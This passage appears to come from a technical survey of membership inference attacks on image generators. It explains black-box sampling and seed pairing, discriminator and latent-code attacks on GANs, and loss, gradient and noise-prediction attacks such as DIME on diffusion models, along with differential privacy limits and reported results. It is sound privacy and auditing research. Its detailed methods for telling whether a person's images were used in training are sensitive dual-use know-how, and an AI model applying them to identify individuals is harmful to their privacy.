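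The likeness measure in that attack compares the candidate with each generated picture using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent content. It also compares embeddings of automatic captions of both. The attacker uses the combined result as a substitute for the probability of generating the candidate, which the attacker cannot observe. The substitute is loose because two photographers' pictures of the same bridge may have similar embeddings even though neither is a copy. Comparing pixels instead can miss a near-copy, since one shifted slightly to the left can differ greatly from the original pixel by pixel.

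Averaging the similarity scores of all the generated pictures can hide a copied training image. Suppose a model reproduces a training image almost exactly in one picture out of 100. If the copy scores 0.95 and the other 99 pictures average 0.60, the overall mean rises only to 0.6035. The maximum score would reveal the copy, but only if the attacker generates one, and a set of 200 pictures has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* averages only the highest-scoring share of the pictures. With either the maximum or a top share, the attacker should generate the same number of pictures for every candidate, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of pictures.

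To calibrate, the attacker needs to know what scores non-members get. *DistractMIA* (2026), an attack on models that answer questions about pictures, uses a small public reference set to choose its settings. An attacker on a generator could score 100 pictures known to be outside the training data and set the threshold at the highest result, aiming for a false-positive rate of about 1%. Even if the 100 pictures were representative, the true rate would exceed 2% about 13% of the time. The error could be much larger if they were unlike the picture being tested, since any generator may produce something close to a plain sunset without having trained on it, but almost none would do so for a cluttered workshop.

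### How many pictures a small difference takes

Sampling error is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two prompts gives pictures closer to a candidate. The true mean similarity scores differ by 0.02, and the scores of single pictures vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the attacker generates m pictures for each prompt, with independent seeds, the difference between the two sample means has a standard deviation of

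0.10 × √(2/m)

For the gap of 0.02 to equal two standard deviations, the standard deviation has to be 0.01, which requires m = 200 pictures per prompt. The attacker therefore needs 400 pictures to compare two prompts. With a deterministic classifier that returns scores, one query per input would be enough, because repeating the query would return the same score.

The table gives the chance that the better prompt also has the higher sample mean, assuming that the means follow a normal distribution.

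| Pictures per prompt | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of picking the better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.071 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.032 | 74% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 84% |
| 200 | 0.010 | 98% |

Even 200 pictures per prompt can be too few. An attacker who accepts only an observed gap of at least two standard deviations will miss the true difference about half the time. Halving the true gap to 0.01 would raise the number of pictures from 200 to 800 per prompt.

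The gap and the spread in this example are illustrative, and real values depend on the prompt and the likeness measure. Tang and colleagues found that a prompt's length and concreteness, among other features, affect how much the images generated from it vary. An attacker would have to generate a trial batch of images to estimate the spread.

Other researchers use far fewer pictures, but mostly to answer easier questions. *Semantic Approach to Quantifying the Consistency of Diffusion Model Image Generation* (2024) recommends at least 20 pictures per prompt to get its consistency score within 1% of a stable average. The score measures how similar a prompt's pictures are to one another, and 20 pictures provide 190 pairs to compare. *Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation* (2025) uses four pictures per prompt to train a system that decides how much computation each prompt should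 get. *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports that the seed had a negligible effect on its results, partly because it used over a thousand prompts, and random errors largely cancel over that many.

Someone testing a single drawing cannot average over a thousand subjects. Dataset inference restores some of the benefit of averaging, but only for a portfolio as a whole.

Noise can also mislead an attacker who tries many inputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 100 prompts are equally good and the attacker scores each on four pictures. With the same spread as before, each prompt's mean score has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the highest-scoring prompt will appear about 0.125 better than average by luck alone, six times the real gap in the example. The attacker should score that prompt again on fresh pictures before relying on it.

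### Fixing the seed

An attacker who can set the seed can remove some of this noise. They pick m seeds and run both prompts with each one, then subtract the scores pair by pair. If a seed tends to produce a composition that suits the candidate, it raises both scores, and the subtraction cancels the shared part. The standard deviation of the average difference becomes

0.10 × √(2(1 − ρ)/m)

where ρ is the correlation between the two prompts' scores under the same seed. The required number of pictures per prompt falls from 200 to 200 × (1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5 it is 100, and with 0.9 it is 20. If the prompts are so different that the seed affects each in its own way, the correlation may be near zero and the attacker gains nothing.

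*Shiva-DiT* (2026), a paper on making diffusion models faster, shows why pairing helps. It compares a faster version of a model with the original on the same prompts and seeds. The average score for how well pictures matched their prompts varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07. The faster version scored only 0.033 to 0.081 higher than the original, but it scored higher under all five seeds. Unpaired runs could easily have hidden such a small difference.

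Using one seed throughout is riskier because the result holds only for that seed. A fixed seed makes the generator deterministic, so one picture per prompt gives a repeatable result. *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2024) tested this in a system where a language model rewrites prompts so that pictures match a description better. With one picture per prompt and a changing seed, the feedback was noisy and progress was slower. With the seed fixed, optimising a single picture gave larger improvements than optimising four or ten. Some of that extra improvement probably came from wording that happened to suit the seed, and it might disappear with another. It is safer to test both prompts on the same set of several seeds.

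All of this works only if the service lets users set the seed and keeps the model and other settings the same between requests. If an app picks a new seed for each request, the attacker in the example still has to pay for 400 pictures.

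## Attacks that use weights or intermediate predictions

An attacker who can see a generator's internals can compute a score for any candidate image directly from the networks, sometimes with a single evaluation, rather than estimating it from hundreds of pictures. Finding a score that depends on whether the image was in the training set is hard, because many internal values depend just as much on how plain or cluttered the image is.

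### Ranking images with a GAN's discriminator

Training pushes a GAN's discriminator to give high values to training images, so an attacker can use it to infer membership. In the attack by Hayes and colleagues, the attacker copies the discriminator, computes D(x) for every image in a pool, sorts the pool by this value and labels the top n images as members, where n is the size of the training set. If the discriminator has overfitted, the members will be at the top.

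One test of the attack used DCGAN, an early GAN built from convolutional layers, trained on a random 10% of CIFAR-10 (6,000 of its 60,000 images). After 400 epochs, or passes through the training set, the 6,000 images the attack ranked highest were exactly the training images. Random guessing would have found 10% of them. Against a hybrid of DCGAN and a VAE, the attack found only 10–20% of the training images at around 250 epochs, but 80% by epoch 400.

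BEGAN, a GAN whose discriminator is an autoencoder, resisted the attack much better. The attack always flags 6,000 images, and here about 1,140 were members and 4,860 were not, which gives a true-positive rate of 19% at a false-positive rate of 9%. BEGAN did worse on faces. When it was trained on 1,323 photographs, a random 10% of Labeled Faces in the Wild, the attack found 62% of the members after 400 epochs.

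Hayes and colleagues also report 95% for a DCGAN trained on about 17,500 retina scans, against 20% for guessing. This result is harder to interpret because the training scans all showed moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy, and the guessing rate implies that the remaining scans in the collection were the non-members. The discriminator may therefore have separated diseased eyes from healthier ones, which it could do without memorising any scan.

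Few attackers will have a discriminator, since developers normally discard it after training. Hayes and colleagues considered a data breach that leaks both the generator and the discriminator.

### Rebuilding the candidate from a latent code

An attacker who has only the generator can measure how closely it can reproduce the candidate. Chen and colleagues assume that a generator is more likely to produce its training images than other images. They cannot compute how likely a GAN is to produce the candidate, so they use the distance between the candidate and the closest image the generator can make.

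To find that image, the attacker picks a latent code z, generates G(z) and measures its distance from the candidate. The weights let them compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in z would change the distance. They adjust z and repeat until the distance stops falling. The search minimises

L(x, G(z)) = λ₁ ‖x − G(z)‖² + λ₂ · LPIPS(x, G(z)) + λ₃ (‖z‖² − d)²

The first term compares pixels. The second, LPIPS, uses a neural network's features to compare details that matter to a human viewer. In the third, d is the number of values in z. A random code from the standard normal distribution has a squared length of about d, so this term keeps the search from ending on a code that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The λs weight the terms.

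A small distance may only mean that the picture is easy to rebuild. Almost any face generator can rebuild an evenly lit face against a blank wall, but even a generator trained on a face with a hat and a busy background has difficulty rebuilding it. Chen and colleagues therefore train a reference model on related but separate images, run the same search on it, and subtract its distance from the target's. An image counts as a likely member when the target rebuilds it unusually well compared with the reference.

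Chen and colleagues tested the attack on GANs trained on 20,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at 64 × 64 pixels. The AUC was at least 0.03 higher than for an attacker with access only to generated pictures. Subtracting the reference distance helped most against VAEGAN, a VAE–GAN hybrid, where it raised the AUC by 0.2. The attack then did better than the one that uses the discriminator, despite having less access. Chen and colleagues attribute this to VAEGAN's training objective, which explicitly rewards reconstructing the training images.

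The attack also worked better when the training set contained every photograph of the people in it than when it contained a random selection. The attacker may therefore be partly detecting the person rather than the particular picture. That is still a privacy problem, but a photographer would need more evidence to prove that a particular photograph was used.

### The loss of a diffusion model

An attacker can use a diffusion model's training loss as the membership score. If the network predicts the noise added to a candidate image unusually well, the image was probably in the training set.

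How well the attack works depends on the timestep t. In *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2025), Pang, Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 attack by Carlini and others worked best with t between 50 and 300 out of 1,000. The best range differs between models and datasets, so the attacker has to look for it using images they already know to be in or out of the training set.

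The loss has the same weakness as the distance in a GAN attack, because a cluttered training image can have a higher loss than a plain image the model has never seen. Carlini and others deal with this by comparing each image with itself. They train shadow models, some with the candidate in the training data and some without, and record the candidate's loss in both groups. The score is a likelihood ratio,

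Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x in the training data) / p(ℓ | x not in the training data)

where ℓ is the loss of x on the target model, and the shadow models supply the two distributions. If a cluttered picture always has a high loss, both distributions lie high, and only an unusual value for that particular picture counts as evidence.

The shadow models have to train on the candidate images, so someone with a new drawing to test would need new shadow models.

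The attack also works much better on models trained for longer. Pang and colleagues quote a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 1% for a CIFAR-10 model after 200 epochs, and 99% after 4,080. (The training set seems to have been 25,000 images, judging by the 5 million and 102 million they list beside those two results.) Truong and colleagues give a figure of over 70% for the same attack. A success rate for diffusion models is therefore hard to interpret without the number of epochs.

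### Gradients as features

Pang and colleagues argue that the loss throws away most of what the weights can provide. If a model has already fitted an image, another training step on that image should change the weights only slightly. The gradient measures that change for every weight:

∇L = 2 (ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε)ᵀ ∇ε_θ(xₜ, t)

The bracket is the prediction error, which the loss already captures. The second factor describes how the prediction depends on each weight, and it can differ between two images with the same loss.

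Their diffusion model for CIFAR-10 has about 114 million weights, so the full gradient is far too large to use as it is. They reduce it as follows:

1. Choose ten evenly spaced timesteps and compute the candidate's loss at each.
2. Either average the losses and compute one gradient (GSA1), or compute a gradient for each timestep (GSA2).
3. Replace each layer's gradient with its squared length, and average over the timesteps in GSA2. This leaves one number per layer.
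4. Train a classifier on these numbers for members and non-members of shadow models, then apply it to the target.

On CIFAR-10, with 8,000 training images and six shadow models, GSA1 had a true-positive rate of 99.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The same kind of attack trained on losses reached about 14%. The likelihood-ratio attack reached only 1.45% with the same number of shadow models and the same 400 epochs of training. For GSA2, the paper reports 78.75% in its text and 97.88% in its results table.

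GSA1 also reached 99.5% on a model trained on 8,000 ImageNet pictures, and 95.4% on an open-source version of Imagen trained on 30,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO. This version had about 250 million weights and made 64 × 64 pixel pictures. Pang and colleagues trained it themselves, so the result is weak evidence about Google's Imagen.

These strong results come from models trained on the same images many times, which makes memorisation easier. The settings Pang and colleagues list imply that Imagen made about 1,280 passes over its training photographs. With shadow models trained for 200,000 steps, GSA2 was 84.9% accurate on a target model trained for 400,000 steps, but only 60.7% accurate on one trained for 200,000. Even the shorter run made more than 400 passes. Attacks of this kind do far worse in pre-training, where a model may be trained on most images only a few times.

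To train the shadow models, the attacker also needs the target's architecture, images similar to its training data and a fair idea of how long the developers trained it. An artist who downloads a model might find all or none of this in its documentation.

### Scores from noise predictions alone

Gradients require the weights. Several cheaper, gray-box attacks need only the network's noise predictions.

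SecMI applies one step of noising and one of denoising to an image, then measures how far the result is from the starting point. The difference should be smaller for images the model was trained on. Do and Alabi, who re-implemented the earlier attacks for comparison, count about 12 queries per candidate image.

PIA uses two. The first query sends the clean image at step 0 and gets back a noise prediction. The attacker then mixes the image with that predicted noise, sends the mixture at a later step t, and checks whether the second prediction agrees with the first:

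score = ‖ ε_θ(x, 0) − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x + σₜ · ε_θ(x, 0), t) ‖,  with  σₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ)

A small difference suggests a member. Since the attacker draws no random noise, repeating the attack gives the same score.

SimA, the attack by Rao and colleagues, needs one query. It sends the candidate image without added noise and measures the size of the predicted noise, ‖ε_θ(x, t)‖. The network has learned to push its input towards the training images it resembles, so the predicted noise should be small if the candidate is itself a training image. For a steadier score, the attacker can average over 10 or 30 noised copies.

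### DIME and the ideal denoiser

All of these scores started as plausible ideas that worked in tests. Do and Alabi instead derive a score from what a perfect denoiser would return if it had trained on a finite set of images x₁, …, xₙ.

Suppose the denoiser receives a noised image g at step t. Any training image could be its source. If the source was xᵢ, the noise must have been (g − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ)/σₜ. The training loss is a squared error, so the best prediction is the average of these n possible noises, weighted by how likely each source is:

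ε*(g, t) = ( g − √ᾱₜ · Σᵢ rᵢ(g) xᵢ ) / σₜ

rᵢ(g) = exp(−‖g − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ‖² / 2σₜ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖g − √ᾱₜ · xⱼ‖² / 2σₜ²)

The weights rᵢ add up to 1, and training images closer to g get more weight. As the noise level σₜ falls towards zero, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest image.

In SimA, the attacker sends g = √ᾱₜ · x, the candidate scaled to match the step, and measures the predicted noise. If x is a member with no close neighbours, the weighted average of the training images is almost exactly x and the predicted noise is close to zero. If x is a non-member near a single training image, the average is that image and the predicted noise is larger.

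It can miss a non-member surrounded by training images. Their average may fall very close to the candidate even though none of them matches it. To capture this case, Do and Alabi imagine drawing a training image at random with the probabilities rᵢ and scaling it by √ᾱₜ. If Y is the result, its expected squared distance from the scaled candidate splits exactly into two parts:

E‖Y − √ᾱₜ · x‖² = σₜ² ‖ε*(√ᾱₜ · x, t)‖² + V

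The first part, the bias term, measures how far the average source lies from the candidate. The crowding term, V, is the total variance of Y and measures how widely the possible sources are spread.

Their example is a training set containing only −1 and 1, with 0 as the candidate. The two numbers are equally likely sources, so the average is 0 and the bias is zero. A score based on bias alone would therefore rate 0, a non-member, at least as highly as either member. The crowding term reveals the mistake because it is 1, ignoring the scaling by √ᾱₜ. For an isolated member, both terms shrink to zero as the noise falls.

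Rao and colleagues knew about such midpoints and expected them to be rare. The midpoint of two photographs generally looks like a double exposure, and nobody is likely to submit one as a candidate. This seems right for unrelated photographs, but an ordinary picture might lie in the middle of a dense cluster of similar ones.

### Estimating both terms with two queries

An attacker cannot compute V directly without the training set, but can estimate it by nudging the input and measuring how the prediction changes. Near an isolated training image, a small nudge doesn't change the likely source, so the whole nudge shows up in the predicted noise. Where training images are close together, the nudge also shifts weight between possible sources. The average source then moves with the input, so the predicted noise changes less.

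The two-query version of DIME works like this:

1. Query the scaled candidate g at step t.
2. Draw a pattern z with a random +1 or −1 for every colour value. Query g + γσₜz at the same step, where γ sets the size of the nudge.
3. Take the length of the second prediction as the bias estimate, B̂.
4. Subtract the first prediction from the second, multiply the difference by z value by value, add up the products and divide by γσₜ. This is the crowding estimate, V̂.
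5. Compute cos φ · B̂² + sin φ · V̂ and call the candidate a member if the result is below a threshold.

For the ideal denoiser and a very small nudge, the expected value of V̂ is d/σₜ − V/σₜ³, not V, where d is the number of colour values. V̂ therefore tends to fall as crowding rises. The angle φ sets the weight and sign of each estimate. The attacker uses images of known membership to choose φ, t, γ and the threshold. With more queries, they repeat steps 2 to 4 using new patterns and average the estimates.

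### How much DIME improves on earlier attacks

Do and Alabi compared the attacks on five models. Four are standard diffusion models that make 32 × 32 images and have about 35 million weights each. The fifth, Guided Diffusion, was trained on ImageNet, has about 550 million weights and makes 256 × 256 images of a requested class. The table gives true-positive rates, in percent, at a false-positive rate of 1%. STL10-U is a collection of unlabelled photographs.

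| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10-U | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training images* | | *25,000* | *25,000* | *10,000* | *30,000* | *about 1.2 million* |
| Loss | 1 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 52.1 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| SecMI | about 12 | 10.5 | 13.3 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| PIA | 2 | 14.2 | 15.3 | 70.5 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| SimA | 1 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 62.7 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| SimA, averaged | 10 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 80.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
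| SimA, averaged | 30 | 16.1 | 18.9 | 79.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| DIME | 2 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 86.2 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| DIME | 31 | 50.8 | 24.8 | 98.0 | 18.8 | 15.3 |

The two-query version beats every earlier attack on four of the five models. On CelebA, SimA with 30 queries does slightly better. The largest gain is on CIFAR-10, where DIME with 31 queries finds about three times as many members as any earlier attack. The AUC there rises only from 0.920 to 0.939, so most of the improvement is among the images the attacker is surest about, which is where an accuser would want it. This suggests that the crowding term helps.

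The ImageNet column deserves the most caution. Its non-members come from ImageNetV2, which other researchers assembled later to imitate the original, and small differences between the two collections could help any of the attacks. Do and Alabi also used a smaller sample here, and SimA's result fell from 9.3% to 1.9% with more queries, which shows how unstable the figures are.

Do and Alabi also used half of the members and half of the non-members to choose the settings. To do the same for CIFAR-10, an attacker would need 12,500 known members, far more than most outsiders could collect.

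The theory describes trained networks only roughly. A network that matched the ideal denoiser exactly would generate only its training images. Real networks also smooth over the ideal denoiser's sudden jumps at low noise, where a tiny change in the input can change which training image is nearest. In practice, the attack tends to work best at early steps, but not the very first ones. The signal was strongest at low noise only in Guided Diffusion, which Do and Alabi attribute to the model's size. If they are right, larger models may behave more like the ideal denoiser, but one large model is weak evidence for a trend.

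### Differential privacy as a limit on every attack

Each new attack extracts more from the same model, so a developer can't conclude from the failure of today's attacks that a model is safe. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

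P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the noise ε in a diffusion model. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let D contain the candidate and D′ be the same dataset without it, and let S be all the models about which a given attacker would answer "member". The left-hand probability is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. So

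TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The same limit applies whether the attacker holds the weights, queries the denoiser or sees only finished pictures, because everything they see comes from the trained model.

With δ near zero and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of members when ε = 1 and about 55% when ε = 4. When ε is above roughly 4.6, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker at that false-positive rate.

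The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a person has five photographs in the training data, the privacy budget for all five is 5ε. Even with ε = 1, an attacker could then detect that person every time at a 1% false-positive rate without violating the guarantee.

### What private training did in practice

The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each image's gradient and adds random noise before updating the weights. This keeps any single image from changing the model much, but the model also learns less from the training images overall.

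Hayes and colleagues used a different private method, which adds noise inside the discriminator as it trains. They used it to train a DCGAN on about 1,600 photographs of ten people. At ε = 1.5, their discriminator attack did no better than guessing, and at ε = 28.3 it reached 85%. However, the generated faces were very poor at any ε below 10.

Chen and colleagues used DP-SGD to train PGGAN, a GAN that generated good faces from CelebA. They added as much noise as they could while the images still looked good. Image quality barely fell, with FID (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) rising from 14.86 to 15.63. But training took ten times as long, and ε exceeded 10¹⁰, which makes the formal guarantee worthless. Their attacks weakened but still beat guessing in every setting. For the other GANs they tried, private training always made image quality unacceptable.

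DP-SGD stopped the attacks on diffusion models almost completely. Do and Alabi trained on 1,000 CelebA faces for 500 epochs. Without DP-SGD, DIME had an AUC of 0.869 and caught 22.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With ε set to 1, 4 or 10, all five attacks tested had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.53, and none caught more than 1.8% of members at the same false-positive rate. At ε = 10, an attacker could catch every member without violating the formal guarantee, so the attacks fell far short of that limit. Pang and colleagues got a similar result with their 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, where DP-SGD cut the AUC of GSA1 from 0.999 to 0.511.

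These results show that the attacks fail, but not that the defence is usable, since the attacks would also fail on a model that had learned almost nothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, which proposes a rival defence, says that DP-SGD substantially degrades the pictures from diffusion models and makes training require much more computation. Its own defence skips certain groups of training images at the timesteps where the model seems most likely to memorise them.

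Pang and colleagues also tested simpler defences that alter the training images. Randomly flipping images left to right reduced the AUC of the loss attack from 0.909 to 0.536, but GSA1 still reached 0.874. RandAugment, which applies a wider range of random changes, reduced GSA1 to 0.518, about as low as DP-SGD did. But RandAugment provides no privacy guarantee, and an attacker who knows about the changes might apply the same ones to the candidate image before computing a score.

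## Membership inference from generated samples alone

An attacker may have only a batch of generated images, without access to the weights or noise predictions or control over the generator's input. They can then only compare those images with the candidate image. The main attacks of this kind date from 2017 to 2020 and target GANs and VAEs, so they are only indirect evidence about today's diffusion models.

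### Scoring a candidate by its nearest picture

Chen and colleagues assume, as in their attack on a generator's weights, that the more likely a generator is to produce an image, the more likely that image was in the training data. This is reasonable because training pushes a generator towards its training images, although a good generator also produces many other images.

The attacker can't compute the probability of producing the candidate x, so Chen and colleagues estimate it with a Parzen window. The attacker collects k generated pictures, g₁ to gₖ. Each adds an amount to the estimate that shrinks with its distance L from the candidate:

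P(x) ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ exp(−L(x, gᵢ))

Suppose the attacker has four pictures, at distances of 0.2, 1.5, 2 and 3 from the candidate.

| Distance | exp(−distance) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.819 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.223 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 4% |

The sum is 1.227, and dividing by four gives an estimate of 0.307. The nearest picture contributes two-thirds of the sum. If the attacker keeps only that term, the estimate drops to 0.205, but the score is much simpler. Because exp(−L) falls as L rises, ranking candidates by their largest term is the same as ranking them by the distance to their nearest picture. The attacker calls a candidate a member if that distance is below a threshold.

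This shortcut is less safe than the example with four pictures suggests. With one picture at distance 0.2 and 19,999 at distance 3, the distant pictures would add about 996 to the sum and the near one 0.8. The nearest picture dominates a large batch only if contributions fall steeply with distance. If all the distances were five times as large, the nearest picture would supply about 98% of the sum. Chen and colleagues report that including more terms made almost no difference in their experiments.

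Some evidence suggests that the full sum is a poor score. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, tried a density estimate of this type with a Gaussian kernel, and it did no better than guessing. They conclude that an attack should ignore every picture that isn't close to the candidate. The density argument therefore seems more useful for motivating the nearest-picture score than for justifying it.

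### Counting the pictures within a radius

The Monte Carlo attack by Hilprecht and colleagues counts how many of n generated pictures fall within a radius r of the candidate:

score(x) = (number of pictures with d(x, gᵢ) ≤ r) / n

With the four pictures above, the score is 1/4 for a radius of 1 and 2/4 for a radius of 1.75. If the radius is too large, distant pictures count again, and if it is too small, almost every candidate scores zero. Hilprecht and colleagues got the best results by setting the radius to the median of the candidates' distances to their nearest pictures.

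With that rule, exactly half of the candidates have at least one picture within the radius. In the single-image test, half of the candidates are members, and the attacker flags the half with the highest scores. Ranking the candidates by their nearest picture would flag the same images if both attacks used the same distance measure, so counting the pictures within the radius adds nothing in this test. Chen and colleagues also found only a small difference. On a PGGAN that they trained on 20,000 faces, their attack had an AUC of 0.54 and the Monte Carlo attack had an AUC of 0.52. Half of that gap came from a correction described below.

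The attack's accuracy depends on how it measures the distance between images. Hilprecht and colleagues compared two measures on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One reduces each image to its 40 main components of variation, and the other compares the directions of the edges in each part of the image. The attack had to tell which of two sets of 100 digits a GAN had trained on. It was right about 75% of the time with the components and 64% with the edges. The attacker needs some similar images to work out the components, but they don't have to be training images.

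Picking out single digits was much harder than picking out sets. Against a VAE trained on about 6,000 digits, the attack was right about single digits 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, but it identified the right set of 100 almost every time. At 60% accuracy, about 60 of the 100 highest-scoring digits come from the training set. Chance would give 50, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so most of those 100 digits come from the correct set in more than 99% of trials. With four times as much training data, accuracy fell to 51% for single digits and 58% for sets.

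Hilprecht and colleagues designed the set test for a regulator who suspects that a company used a particular dataset. The regulator's task is easier than the one most investigators face, because the regulator knows that one of two sets was in the training data and the other wasn't.

### Correcting for plain images

Plain images mislead this attack just as they mislead the one that uses the weights, and Chen and colleagues again correct for them with a reference model. The attacker collects pictures from both models and subtracts one nearest distance from the other:

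L_cal(x) = L(x, nearest picture from the target) − L(x, nearest picture from the reference)

Suppose one candidate is a cluttered training image and another is a plain image from outside the training data.

| Candidate | Distance to target | Distance to reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member, cluttered | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.70 |
| Non-member, plain | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Ranking the images only by their distance to the target model's samples makes the plain non-member look more likely to be a member than the cluttered image. Ranking them by the difference between the target's and the reference model's distances reverses the order, because the target comes far closer to the cluttered image than the reference does, while both models match the plain image equally well.

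Chen and colleagues also derive the difference from Bayes' rule. If members and non-members are equally common, the probability of membership is roughly σ(−L_cal), where σ is the logistic function. That gives 67% for the member and just under 50% for the non-member. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on the units used to measure distance. The derivation also uses one reference model to represent every model the developer might have trained without the candidate, which is a strong simplification.

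Calibration barely helped the attacker who had only generated pictures. For targets trained on celebrity faces, Chen and colleagues used a reference GAN trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the AUC rose by 0.01 at most. This is probably because the nearest of 20,000 random pictures is still a poor match for a particular face. Both distances then depend heavily on which pictures happened to be generated, and subtracting one from the other doesn't remove that randomness. The gain could be much larger on data other than images. Calibration raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.84 for a generator of hospital records trained on 2,048 patients.

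The reference model must not have been trained on the candidate image, or the subtraction would cancel the evidence of membership. This is easy to ensure for a private scan but harder for a picture that has circulated online for years.

### Training a surrogate on the target's pictures

Hayes and colleagues avoid choosing a distance measure by training a discriminator of their own, since an outsider can't get the target's. Their attack works on any generator, including those that never had a discriminator:

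1. Collect a large number of pictures from the target.
2. Train a new GAN, the surrogate, with those pictures in the role of the real images.
3. Rank the candidates with the surrogate's discriminator and flag the top ones, exactly as in the attack that uses the target's own discriminator.

If the target has overfitted, the images it generates should cluster around its training images. The surrogate's discriminator, which has learned to recognise the generated images, should then also give high values to the real training images, even though it never receives them.

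Hayes and colleagues tested membership inference from generated samples alone on DCGANs, each trained on a random tenth of Labeled Faces in the Wild or CIFAR-10. The attack found 40% of the training images for Labeled Faces in the Wild and 37% for CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing. However, most of the images it flagged were not in the training set. Of the 1,323 faces it flagged, about 530 were members and 790 were not. The false-positive rate was about 7% for both datasets.

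Against the hybrid of DCGAN and a VAE, the attack found 38% of the faces but only 20% of the CIFAR-10 images. The surrogate was always a DCGAN, so the difference in design may have made the attack less successful on CIFAR-10. The hybrid had also overfitted less on CIFAR-10, judging by the attack on its own discriminator, and this could explain the drop equally well.

The attack did best on a face generator trained only on the ten people with the most photographs, where it found 63% of the members, compared with about 12% for guessing. Medical images are the usual example of why membership inference matters, but on retina scans the attack barely beat guessing (22% against 20%) unless the attacker already had some of the training scans.

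Chen and colleagues tested the surrogate attack on GANs trained on 20,000 celebrity faces. It did slightly better than their own output-only attack, with an AUC on PGGAN of 0.56 compared with 0.54. Both figures are too close to chance (0.5) to support a claim that a particular person's photo was in the training set.

### What choosing the latent code adds

Randomly generated pictures are rarely close to a given candidate. If a service lets users set the latent code, the attacker can search for a closer picture, even without the weights needed to compute a gradient. Chen and colleagues use Powell's method for this search. The attacker changes the code along one direction, requests pictures at several points, keeps the code whose picture is nearest to the candidate, and moves on to the next direction. After each round, the method uses the overall movement to choose better directions.

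The table gives AUCs without calibration for GANs trained on 20,000 faces. The training set contains every photograph of the selected people. WGAN-GP is a GAN with a modified loss that makes training more stable.

| Attacker's access | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Choice of latent code | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Weights | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

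For three of the four GANs, an attacker who can choose the latent code gets most or all of the advantage of having the weights, so a company that relies on keeping its weights private may be less safe than it thinks. With calibration, however, the weights help the attacker considerably more. The AUC for PGGAN reaches 0.68 with them and 0.58 without them.

The search also requires many pictures. If the code has 100 values and each direction takes ten pictures, one round needs 1,000 pictures. Chen and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, which would require up to 10,000 pictures for a single candidate. Unlike a random batch, these pictures are of little use for testing the next candidate.

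### Why one distance attack failed and another succeeded

Hayes and colleagues also tried an attack that averaged the Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two images' pixel values) from the candidate image to all the generated images. It did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues instead used only the distance to the nearest generated image, and report AUCs above 0.95 on GANs trained on up to 512 faces.

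Averaging distances hides a rare copy, just as averaging similarity scores does. For squared distances,

average of ‖x − gᵢ‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + V

where μ is the average of all the generated pictures and V is their total variance. V is the same for every candidate, so the score depends only on how far the candidate is from the average picture. A typical-looking face gets a good score and an unusual one a bad score, whether or not they were in the training data. Hayes and colleagues averaged plain distances, for which the formula isn't exact, but the problem is much the same.

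The distance measure doesn't explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues also compared faces pixel by pixel in this attack, and squaring the distance doesn't change which picture is nearest.

Training-set size explains part of it. These are the AUCs that Chen and colleagues report for the nearest-picture attack without calibration:

| Training faces | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
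| PGGAN | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Hayes and colleagues used 6,000 images for CIFAR-10, and at that size even the nearest-picture attack might have done little better than guessing. But they used only 1,323 faces, which is within the range where the attack still worked well on both GANs.

Generator quality may explain some of the remaining difference. Chen and colleagues say the faces from Hayes and colleagues' generators didn't look good, and their own attack had an AUC of only 0.51 on a DCGAN trained on 20,000 faces. If a generator can't produce anything close to its training images, the nearest generated picture reveals little. Hilprecht and colleagues also blame poor samples for their attack's weak results on CIFAR-10.

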